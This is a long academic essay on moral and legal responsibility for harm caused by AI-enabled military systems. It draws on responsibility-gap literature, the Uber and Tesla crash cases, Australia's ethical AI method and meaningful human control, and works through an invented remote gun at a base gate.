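Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, suggest that armed forces make the commander's choice easier to judge by classifying AI systems using strict technical, ethical and cultural criteria, so that everyone knows which system suits which mission. If a chain of command deliberately used a different system, it would be responsible for the harm. If it used the right one and something unexpected happened, people should treat the outcome like that of a human decision made in good faith.

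Nalin and Tripodi also describe a munition that carries on towards a radar station while a family drives past. A verdict of "good faith" would be too lenient. If there is a road beside the radar, somebody should expect a family to drive along it, so a munition that can't take account of a passing car is the wrong system to use there.

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) makes a related distinction between systems that extend their users' will and systems to which users offload it. A commander who decides that any vehicle on a closed road is hostile, and sets a gun to stop such vehicles, is extending their will even if nobody can intervene later. A commander who turns on the gun to avoid having to work out which cars are dangerous is offloading the decision. Offloading doesn't reduce the commander's responsibility, and doing it carelessly is a reason for blame.

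### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but aren't mature enough to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison instead shows that someone can be held responsible. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and made them fight, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings the children carried out. It is negligent to hand a dangerous task to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it.

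Simpson and Müller find a different gap, which exists for all engineered systems. In their example, a public authority decides how reliable a bridge must be, including which earthquakes it must survive and how heavy a vehicle it must carry, in this case 5 tons. They call this the tolerance level. If a 7-ton truck brings the bridge down, the driver is to blame. If the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to protect against such rain could do more good elsewhere.

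They apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities set how reliably a weapon must spare civilians, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only within the stated limits. If they all do this properly and the weapon still kills a civilian, the death is a tragedy but may be nobody's fault. Someone has to count the results of many uses to tell whether the weapon met the standard, because a single death can't show this, just as one patient's hallucinations can't show whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe.

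They consider such deaths acceptable only if civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would pose, and if that risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller care about the risk to each person as well as the total number of deaths. To explain why, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying.

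| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely and the rest partly | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

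Protecting most people by putting a minority at greater risk causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Protecting half the population completely is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think robots could likewise distribute risk unequally without leaving anyone worse off, if they removed the risk to one side's soldiers and reduced the risk to civilians on the other side.

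Whether a remote gun at the gate is justified depends largely on what it is compared with. It may endanger drivers less than a frightened guard with a rifle, but more than a barrier and some concrete blocks. If the barrier and blocks are enough, the base can't justify the gun by pointing out that guards are worse. The testers also need to check the results for different groups of drivers, because a classifier might raise fewer false alarms overall but more for old, overloaded cars. It would then shift the risk onto poorer families, much like the policy that sacrifices a few people to protect the rest.

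### Agreeing to answer in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people can close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility in advance. Designers, developers or commanders may go ahead with a weapon without knowing everything it will do, hope that nothing goes wrong, and accept that they will be responsible if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit". They think it is permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones. This restriction makes sense because, if the gamble fails with a lethal weapon, the people who die are not those who chose to take it.

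A promise to answer for something doesn't make a person blameworthy for it. Suppose a colonel signs a form accepting responsibility for everything the gun does, and the gun then fails in a way no reasonable test could have revealed. The colonel should face the victim's family, explain what happened and make sure they receive compensation, but the failure is no reason to think worse of the colonel's character. The promise must be voluntary, and a private who signs because a sergeant is waiting for the form has hardly chosen to accept responsibility.

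Advance agreements work better for accountability, which is a duty people can take on. Miller similarly argues that an army can redesign a role to include a duty that nobody had before, and then hold whoever fills the role to it.

### Four gaps with different remedies

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. They think Matthias described only the first in the table, the culpability gap. The examples and remedies here are illustrations for the gate.

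| Gap | Problem | Example at the gate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody is fit to blame for the harm | Everyone acted reasonably, but the operator had too little time to recognise a bread van | Give people the time and power to prevent the harm |
| Moral accountability | The people involved can't explain their actions to those affected | The operator can tell the baker's family only that the screen showed "threat" | Teach operators what the label means and when it tends to be wrong |
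| Public accountability | Officials can't explain their decisions to a court, parliament or the public | The contractor keeps the reasons for the threshold secret | Put a right of access in the contract and name an official who must testify |
| Active responsibility | People don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't carry it out | The engineers think false alarms are the army's problem | Assign the duty to a named engineer and allow time for it |

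A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Access to the contractor's files would let the ministry explain the threshold to parliament, but it wouldn't give the operator more time. Prosecuting the operator wouldn't help parliament understand the threshold. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control as a general remedy. One of its conditions, called tracing, is that someone must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

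### Many hands

Responsibility can also get lost even when no learning machine is involved. The political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands in 1980 with government officials in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, complex technology makes the problem worse by making it harder to work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible.

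Suppose, for illustration, that the plan for the gate gives operators 8 seconds to decide, which is 3 more than they need. Four people then make small changes:

- A ministry official saves money by buying a camera with a shorter range.
- A developer adds a step that checks the image for errors.
- A security engineer encrypts the video link.
- The commander removes a concrete block so that supply lorries can get through, which lets cars approach faster.

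Each change gives the operator 1 second less. Together they leave 4 seconds for a decision that takes 5. None would have mattered alone, and all four people could truthfully say that the original plan had time to spare.

Miller answers the problem of many hands with joint responsibility. In his example, a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They share an aim, and each relies on the others to do their part. Each person is therefore responsible for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the death.

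This is a good account of a drone crew, but it fits the four people at the gate less well. They may all have wanted the gun to work safely, but they made their changes separately and didn't know about each other's. No one had the job of adding up the seconds. If one engineer is in charge of the total and can reject any change that uses too much of it, that engineer, or whoever overruled them, is responsible for a shortage of time.

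### What command responsibility covers

Armies have traditionally dealt with many hands by making the commander answer for the whole unit. But the criminal doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, is much narrower. As Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains, it makes commanders criminally responsible for failing to act when their subordinates commit crimes. A prosecutor has to prove that:

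1. the superior had effective control over a subordinate;
2. the superior knew about the subordinate's crime, or met a legal standard under which they should have known;
3. the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it.

Some lawyers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as the subordinate, since a commander can direct it, restrict it to an area and withdraw it. Spadaro objects that commanders can do this with any weapon. The legal doctrine concerns a relationship between people, and courts look for signs of it such as the power to promote or discipline someone. The doctrine also requires the subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and a machine can't have a guilty mind.

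Spadaro finds similar difficulties with treating the human operator as the one who committed the crime. An operator who honestly believes that a family are bombers doesn't intend to attack civilians. The operator may therefore have committed no war crime for which the commander could be responsible under this doctrine. Commanders can still be guilty of their own crimes, such as ordering an attack on people they know to be civilians.

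Spadaro thinks the doctrine is still useful for working out what commanders must do to prevent war crimes. But a ministry that writes "the commander is responsible" in its manual shouldn't assume that a court could convict the commander of an unexpected killing. A family also shouldn't have to wait for a conviction to be compensated. The ministry can promise beforehand to compensate any innocent person the gun hits, whether or not anyone was at fault.

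Spadaro also cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. If investigators think the same way, they may accept "the system decided" as an explanation and stop looking for the people who chose its settings.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall too heavily on one person, as in Elish's moral crumple zones, where blaming the operator protects a technology and its makers. Two fatal road accidents illustrate the problem, although the driver was partly at fault in both.

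On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing how it classified her, partly because Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. To reduce false alarms, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving.

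The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers weakly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez, the only person charged, initially faced a charge of negligent homicide, but pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

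Vasquez could have watched the road, so she wasn't blamed for something entirely outside her control. But people find it very hard to keep watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber's managers had removed the colleague who might have helped her. The prosecution addressed her failure but not the managers'.

A civil jury divided the fault in the other case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped a phone and reached down for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla blamed him alone. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated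 what Autopilot could do and allowed drivers to use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge refused in February 2026.

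The jury's percentages determined how much each party owed in compensation, but they don't measure how badly each behaved. The punitive damages suggest that the jurors judged Tesla's conduct more harshly than its 33% share implies. The case also shows that a manufacturer can still be liable when users predictably fail to pay attention, even if it told them to.

The maker of the gun at the gate might be better protected from liability than Tesla. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition gives contractors a reason to disclose faults. Officials who approve a specification may also be taking over much of the contractor's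 responsibility, perhaps without noticing.

### Who answers for the family's car

In another illustrative case, a family of four is driving home from the market in an old car, so heavily loaded that its rear end hangs low. The classifier labels the car a threat and the barrier closes. The driver notices the barrier too late and hits it. The only operator on duty is watching two screens and, after noticing the label, has 4 seconds left to decide. The operator checks that nobody is on the pavement and selects the car. The gun fires and kills both parents.

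All the designers' conditions for using the gun held, but an inquiry discovers that the classifier flags heavily loaded cars eight times as often as other cars. The developers found this in trials and reported it to the ministry on page 212 of a technical document, but nobody at the ministry passed it on.

| | Knew | Controlled | Had agreed to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | That loaded cars cause more false alarms | The budget, the contract and who received the developers' report | Buying a suitable system, passing on its known faults and compensating victims |
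| Developer | The same, and that more training images would probably help | The classifier and the warnings on the screen | Meeting the agreed error rates and disclosing faults |
| Tester | That the final tests included hardly any loaded cars | The test plan and the certificate | Stating the conditions in which the gun is fit for use |
| Commander | That the certificate requires two operators | Staffing, the threshold and whether to use the gun | The decision to use the gun, and keeping to the certificate |
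| Operator | That labels are often wrong, but nothing about loaded cars | Whether to select this car, with 4 seconds to decide | Checking the car and the pavement, and refusing when in doubt |

The ministry official who received the report and didn't pass it on seems most to blame. The official knew about the danger, had agreed to warn the base and could have done so with an email. The commander is also seriously at fault. Even if headquarters had refused to send enough people for two operators, the commander could have locked the gun and relied on the barrier.

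The tester is to blame if the certificate didn't mention that the tests had hardly covered loaded cars. The developers kept to the letter of their agreement, but they can't have tried very hard to draw attention to a lethal fault that they described on page 212. The operator deserves little or no blame, because a car that crashes into a closed barrier looks like an attack, and nobody had given the operator the information or time needed to see that it might not be one. The operator should still explain to the inquiry what was on the screen and why they selected the car.

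These judgements don't have to add up to 100%, unlike the shares of fault in the Tesla verdict. The official's failure was worse, but that doesn't make the commander's decision to run the gate with one operator any more excusable.

If the ministry had passed on the warning and an operator with 8 seconds had ignored it, the operator would deserve much more of the blame. If everyone had done their job and the gun had met a justifiable standard of reliability, there might be nobody to blame for the parents' deaths. The ministry would still have to explain the deaths to the children and pay compensation, because it had agreed to.

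The people named in the table should fill it in together before the base uses the gun, starting with the last column. For each duty, they should check that the person who accepts it has the knowledge and control it requires. An operator can't sensibly agree to refuse when in doubt if nobody explains which cars should raise doubts. If the operator can't get the information or the time, the duty has to go to someone who can prevent the harm in another way, such as a commander who keeps the gun locked on market days. If nobody can accept a duty, the gun isn't ready for use.

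## Turning ethical principles into requirements

Operators can keep a promise to refuse when in doubt only if engineers build weapons that give them the chance. Official principles offer engineers little help, because nobody can build or measure "humans remain responsible". Principles also seem to have little influence on the people who read them. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) cite a survey of software engineering students and professional developers. Those who had read a code of ethics did not give significantly different answers from those who hadn't.

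### From a principle to a test

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes a hierarchy for turning values into designs, with values at the top, norms for acting on them in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Each requirement exists for the sake of a norm, and each norm for the sake of a value.

At the gate, the principle that humans remain responsible leads to the norm that whoever selects a car must have had a real opportunity to refuse. A team might derive these requirements from it (the numbers are an illustration):

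| Requirement | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|
| The operator has at least 8 seconds between seeing a label and the last moment to fire, at the highest speed the road allows | Test drivers approach at that speed 50 times, by day and by night, while the reviewer times each run |
| The gun can't fire at a car that no operator has selected | Testers try to fire with no car selected, with a different car selected and with the video link cut |
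| One button clears the label from both screens, closes the barrier and records the refusal | The reviewer refuses 20 labels and compares the screens, the barrier and the log |
| The commander doesn't punish a careful refusal that turns out to be wrong | The reviewer reads the standing orders and interviews operators in private |

The hierarchy can also be traced from a requirement back to the principle behind it. An official who wants to save money on the camera can find out what the 8 seconds are for before reducing that time.

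A system can meet every requirement derived from an ethical principle without satisfying the principle. For example, an operator may have 8 seconds to decide and a working refusal button, yet not know that the classifier can misidentify loaded cars. Reviewers therefore have to test each requirement and judge whether the requirements are sufficient together.

### Whose values count

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a method for deciding which values should come first in a design. The design team identifies direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. It works out what both groups care about, checks this by observing and interviewing them, and studies how technical choices help or harm those values. The team repeats this work as the design changes.

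The operators and the commander at the gate are direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders include drivers, people at the bus stop, ambulance crews and families whose windows face the camera. Van Diggelen and colleagues include comradeship among the values at stake in defence, alongside more obvious ones such as physical integrity, privacy and freedom. Comradeship matters here because an operator who refuses to fire may feel they are letting down the guards outside.

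Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control of drones*, imagine two soldiers on a UN peace mission who use an unarmed drone for reconnaissance. The drone can still frighten villagers by flying low, so a team that talked to the villagers might make a minimum altitude a requirement.

Steen and colleagues compare four ethical perspectives, which would lead to different additions at the gate:

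- A utilitarian weighs outcomes, so the screen might estimate the casualties from firing and from holding fire.
- A deontologist emphasises duties and people's capacity to decide for themselves. The screen might show the evidence without recommending an action.
- Relational ethics concerns how people treat each other over time, which might lead the team to install a loudspeaker so that guards can talk to drivers.
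- Virtue ethics concerns how people develop good judgement, and might lead the team to replay old cases in training.

Steen and colleagues suggest using all four in parallel. That works for the loudspeaker and the training, but an operator with 8 seconds can't study many extra figures.

Another, deeper problem with the casualty estimate is that, as Steen and colleagues point out, the safety of one's own troops and the goodwill of the local population have no common measure. The result also depends on which effects the team counts. Steen and colleagues count effects in the mission area over several days, but a similar limit at the gate would leave out shops that close after a year of interrupted traffic.

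Better design can remove some conflicts between values. For example, the steel barrier protects both guards and drivers, which no classifier threshold can do. Other conflicts remain. Keeping footage of every car would help an inquiry but would also give the base a record of a thousand drivers' movements each day. The team might delete footage after 24 hours unless the classifier labelled the car or somebody complained. A driver who complains on the third day would then have no footage as evidence, so someone with authority over the project should explicitly accept that consequence.

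### Finding where values collide

Teams can look for such conflicts with a moral risk analysis, in which they work through a scenario and stop wherever serving one value harms another. An ordinary safety analysis focuses on faults and accidents, but values can also conflict when every component works as intended. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend immersing stakeholders in a morally sensitive task to find out which values matter. They think this requires understanding the context in detail, since a small change in circumstances can greatly alter what is right.

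Here is an invented scenario for the gate:

1. **An ambulance approaches with its siren on.** The team must decide whether the classifier may label ambulances. Exempting them protects patients but exposes the guards. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, note that attackers in Iraq and Afghanistan used ambulances as car bombs.
2. **The classifier labels it and the barrier closes.** An ordinary driver loses a minute, but the patient may lose their life.
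3. **The ambulance driver gets out and runs towards the barrier, shouting.** The operator can't hear the driver, and the guards may feel threatened.
4. **The hospital asks for the footage the next day.** The base refuses because the footage would reveal what the camera can't see.

For each step, the team records which values conflict, who makes the decision and what that person knows. It can then require, for example, an intercom at the barrier, a direct line to the ambulance dispatcher, and a reviewer from outside the base who is cleared to watch the footage. The dispatcher's call shouldn't open the barrier automatically, because attackers can steal an ambulance.

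The team's findings depend on who takes part. Soldiers would probably notice the danger in step 3, but the team might need a paramedic to explain how much a minute matters in step 2.

### Australia's method

Blanchard and colleagues knew of only three methods from defence organisations for applying AI principles, two American and one Australian. Britain has since issued a directive, JSP 936. Devitt and colleagues developed the Australian method, which isn't official policy, from a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019 with 104 participants from 45 organisations.

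On an online platform, 56 of the participants proposed 84 hypotheses about ethical AI and added 227 pieces of evidence for or against them. The organisers kept hypotheses that had the agreement of more than 80% of voters and enough evidence and contributors. After further consultation, they arranged the results into 20 topics under five "facets":

| Facet | What a team has to settle | Topics |
|---|---|---|
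| Responsibility | Which people answer for the system | Command, education |
| Governance | How people keep the system under control | Human factors, transparency, scope, effectiveness, resilience, integration, confidence |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it | Safety, test and evaluation, supply chain, sovereign capability, data subjects, misuse and risks, authority pathway |
| Law | How to keep its use lawful | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
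| Traceability | What records to keep of its actions | Accountability, explainability |

This procedure gave the topics some support but left odd gaps. For example, Devitt and colleagues discuss distinction and proportionality, but neither is a topic under law.

The method has three tools. The first is a checklist with six steps:

1. Describe the military context.
2. Explain which kinds of decision the AI supports.
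3. Explain how it works with human operators, and how the design guards against misuse.
4. State which ethical frameworks the team is using.
5. Employ experts in relevant subjects.
6. Verify and validate the system.

The risk matrix is a table with a row for each project activity and columns for the ethical issue, risk, actions, timeline, outcome, person responsible and status.

For projects above a certain level of ethical risk, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). The draft template covers the checklist's subjects in more detail. The contractor must name the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical tests, and explain how it will supervise subcontractors. The defence department can use the plan in the weapons review that Article 36 requires.

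The LEAPP is potentially the strongest of these tools because a ministry can make it part of a contract. But Devitt and colleagues don't specify what level of risk makes it necessary, and the draft ranks it below the contractor's plans for software management and verification. A contractor could take that ranking as a reason to put the schedule ahead of an ethical test.

### What the trial found

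In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) carried out the first formal trial of the method. They applied it to an imagined command-and-control system based on Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, Allied IMPACT let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, which would normally take about 68 people.

One person worked on the trial full-time between 16 November 2020 and 14 February 2021, although Gaetjens and colleagues also describe the time available as around eight weeks. That person read documents, interviewed six experts, watched a demonstration and examined the system under all 20 topics. The trial used an adapted version of the checklist, but not the risk matrix or the LEAPP.

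Gaetjens and colleagues concluded that the Australian armed forces needed three policies: one on who is accountable for decisions made by or with AI, one on training and one on data. They also advised developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm isn't always the best, since a less efficient one may suit human decision-making better. Allied IMPACT's operators choose from a menu of "plays", such as searching an area. The researchers asked whether an operator would be accountable for a bad result if they could see a better option that wasn't on the menu.

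They also wrote seven scenarios about serious risks. In one, a ground robot finds toys and children's books in a building, and the system classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers outside suspect they are enemy fighters. The system gives no confidence level, but the commander trusts it and orders tear gas instead of lethal force. The people turn out to be fighters, and soldiers are killed or wounded. The scenario is useful because it shows a commander making a humane choice and still being misled by the system. Nobody tested the scenarios on operators during the trial.

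This was a good result for two or three months of one person's work, but it consists mostly of questions and policy recommendations. An engineer would still have to decide, for instance, how to calculate a confidence level. The trial was also not independent, since Devitt was the lead author of the method. Gaetjens and colleagues recommend rating each topic from 1 to 3 for relevance, so that small teams can concentrate on the most serious risks. They also want worked examples and a glossary that defines even basic terms such as "ethical risk".

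The method was tested more fully on Athena AI, a targeting aid from a small Australian company. It warns operators about people and objects they are not allowed to attack, such as people who are surrendering. In an article also called *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe how the developers worked through scenarios from a former military lawyer and held workshops with ethicists and lawyers. This work produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also made better ethical decision-making a core performance measure and goes through its risk matrix at every project milestone.

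Those habits seem more valuable than any particular form. However, Roberson and colleagues include people from the company and from the team behind the method, and independent evaluation was still under way when they wrote. They don't report whether operators made better decisions with Athena AI.

### Choices that guidance can't avoid

Blanchard and colleagues criticise the Australian method for not explaining how to derive requirements from its facets, and the trial largely supports this criticism. They argue that anyone who writes such guidance must make five choices, each of which affects the ethical result.

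Guidance that divides a project's life cycle into too few stages will miss problems, but too many stages make it unwieldy because people have to repeat the same questions. If the gate project had only "design", "develop" and "deploy" stages, the decision to remove a concrete block might not be reviewed, because the gun would already be in the "deploy" stage. Allies that divide projects differently may also struggle to accept each other's assurances.

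**Stakeholders.** A team can consult stakeholders and do the ethical analysis itself, or it can let them help reach the conclusions. Helping reach the conclusions gives stakeholders more influence, but this becomes harder as the group grows, and people can't judge a system whose details are kept secret from them. For the gate, the team could consult residents widely about the barrier and give a few people with clearance a say over the gun.

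**Accountability goals.** The goal of accountability can be to make people comply with rules, have them report what they did, let others oversee them, or enforce consequences. Checks before use mainly serve compliance, while published reports afterwards do more for transparency and public trust. Blanchard and colleagues also list seven things to settle: what the accountability is for, what it covers, who must answer, to whom, by which standard, through what process and with what consequences. Settling these turns a vague duty into one a reviewer can check. For example, the base commander might have to explain every shot to a ministry inspector within a week, and the inspector would judge the explanation against the conditions on the gun's certificate and could lock the gun.

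Internal auditors have better access to information than external ones, but they are checking their own organisation's work. Metrics help predict how a system will behave, but they can hide conflicts between principles. For example, a false-alarm rate doesn't show whether residents find the barrier fair.

**Transparency.** An organisation can be open about how a system works or about how people developed it. The base can't publish the classifier's threshold without helping attackers, but it can publish who chose the threshold and how the ministry decides what to keep secret.

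Blanchard and colleagues mostly leave these choices to each organisation. That is reasonable for an academic paper, but someone in the ministry has to make the choices before a contractor can start work.

### A combat aircraft and a civilian checklist

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a much larger example. In 2019, Germany and France began a joint concept study for a fighter that would work with drones and other forces. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the ethics of FCAS, with participants from ministries, universities, campaign groups and the church. The forum aimed to turn ethical demands into requirements and link them to the rules of engagement.

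Early in the programme, nine Airbus engineers took a first step by listing eight possible uses of AI, from maintenance to aiming weapons, in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* (Azzano, Boria et al.). They couldn't sort these neatly into harmless and dangerous uses because the functions depend on each other.

Engineers working on target recognition tried ALTAI, a list of questions about trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. They used the sections on transparency and accountability and found about 90% of the questions fully applicable. This suggests that defence engineers don't have to invent all their own questions. But a question can be applicable even if nobody knows what a good answer would be. The engineers also left the section on human agency and oversight for later, although it is probably the most important one for a weapon.

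Azzano and colleagues recommend that the developers of the recognition software go through the questions themselves, with help from trained specialists. They also want meaningful human control at the main points of the design, but this remains a principle until someone specifies those points and what a pilot must be able to do at each.

### One complete row

Devitt and colleagues include a sample row in their risk matrix. The issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the action is to "evaluate bias and conduct de-biasing", and the status is "50% complete". The outcome is less risk to the project, for example because stakeholders support it more. The row has no criterion for deciding when the bias is small enough. The risk column also covers only risks to the project's objectives, so a team could fill it in without mentioning anyone the system might hurt.

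A more useful row for the gate might address the classifier's eightfold bias against heavily loaded cars, which led to the deaths of the parents in the family from the market. If one car in ten were heavily loaded, nearly half of the day's five labels on the strict setting would fall on loaded cars.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Training and testing the classifier |
| Ethical issue | Trust (test and evaluation): innocent people in loaded cars face a much higher risk of attack |
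| Risk | High: an operator may kill a family, and the ministry would probably have to withdraw the gun |
| Actions | Record 2,000 different loaded cars with innocent drivers and keep these recordings for the final test; retrain the classifier on other recordings |
| Timeline | Record in weeks 1 to 8, retrain by week 12, test in week 13, before the delivery decision in week 16 |
| Outcome | On the strict setting, the classifier labels no more than 12 of the 2,000 cars and at least 80 of 100 mock car bombs |
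| Person responsible | A named engineer at the developer runs the test; a named safety officer at the ministry can refuse delivery |
| Status | Open: 640 cars recorded; the gun stays locked until the classifier passes |

The aim is to label fewer than 1 in 100 loaded cars. A classifier that labelled exactly 1 in 100 would average 20 labels in the test and have less than a 5% chance of producing 12 or fewer. The existing classifier would average about 47.

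The test with mock bombs is necessary because explosives are heavy too. Developers could make the classifier ignore how low a car sits, but it might then miss real attackers. Even if the classifier labeled only 1 in 100 loaded cars, that would be about three times the current rate for other cars, and the commander has to decide whether that is acceptable. If the classifier can't pass both tests, the base can still use its labels to close the barrier, but not to choose targets.

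### Signs of failure

A requirement such as "the system shall provide appropriate human control" can go unchallenged through many meetings because it is vague enough for everyone to agree with. A manager can check for this by asking two reviewers separately what result would count as a failure. If they can't answer or they disagree, the requirement needs to be more specific.

Some demands, such as treating drivers with respect, don't have a sensible numerical test. The team should keep these as questions for a named person to answer in writing. Blanchard and colleagues warn that compliance is likely to become superficial if it is measured only with numbers.

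Another bad sign is a stakeholder list that includes only people with access to the base. The Canberra workshop included the Red Cross, universities and arms manufacturers, but no organisation representing people who live near such weapons. Civilians may be hard to involve in a city under attack, since anyone seen helping the base could become a target. But the team can ask the hospital about ambulance routes and the bus company about queues without revealing anything about the gun. If it can't safely speak to residents, it should record whose views are missing and assign someone to argue on those people's behalf.

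If the first entry in the risk matrix is dated after the contract for the gun, the team was probably justifying a decision that others had already made. The same is likely if the matrix has forty closed rows and none of them changed the design, cost money or caused a delay.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes how organisations turn principles into logs, checklists and formal approvals, which may show control only on paper. These procedures can end up as prompts on the operator's screen. At the gate, the ministry might add a box the operator must tick to confirm that an attack is proportionate. Ticking it would take a second the operator needs to watch the pavement, and an inquiry could later treat the tick as proof that the operator had looked.

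## Dividing tasks so that people keep control

An operator who has to tick a box before each shot, but has no time to look at the street, is in the loop but has very little control. According to Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have discussed this problem as "nominal human control". "Meaningful human control" is supposed to be the opposite, but the campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase as a political demand, and a design team can't work out from the phrase alone which tasks to give people.

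The most influential attempt to define meaningful human control comes from philosophy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Agoraphobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, as when someone sees an injured person in the street and knows they should help, but can't make themselves go outside. Brainwashing means the process isn't the victim's own, because they act on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same requirements to people and machines together. They call the two resulting conditions tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary.

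### Tracking

A system under meaningful human control changes its behaviour when the relevant human reasons change, just as the mercury in a thermometer moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the details from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. Suppose soldiers use a system to find out whether there are children at a target. It tracks that fact if:

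- it would report children if they were there;
- it would not report children if they weren't.

The system must also track the soldiers' reasons. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the attack has to stop.

A system can give right answers for a long time without tracking what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The gate's classifier has a similar fault if it responds to how low a car sits. Testers can check by filming the same old car empty, loaded with bricks and loaded with mock explosives. Quite possibly no camera can tell bricks from explosives in a closed boot. If so, the classifier can't track the reason for shooting, and its label justifies only closing the barrier and looking more closely.

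Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no classifier is perfect and leave it to people to set a reasonable standard for each purpose. Tracking therefore doesn't settle whether catching 80 of every 100 car bombs is enough.

It also doesn't require the system to follow whoever is nearest. A self-driving car should obey traffic law, not its driver's interpretation of it. If the gun doesn't fire because a child is within 20 metres, it frustrates the operator but tracks the reasons of the commander who set the rule. Designers can often improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, and the concrete blocks at the gate do a similar job.

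Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons by how close they are to the action, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains. An intention to brake now is close, while a wish to get home without hurting anyone is more distant. A system can track the close reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distant ones. At the gate, the gun may hit exactly the car the operator selected, even though the operator's purpose was to protect people like the driver.

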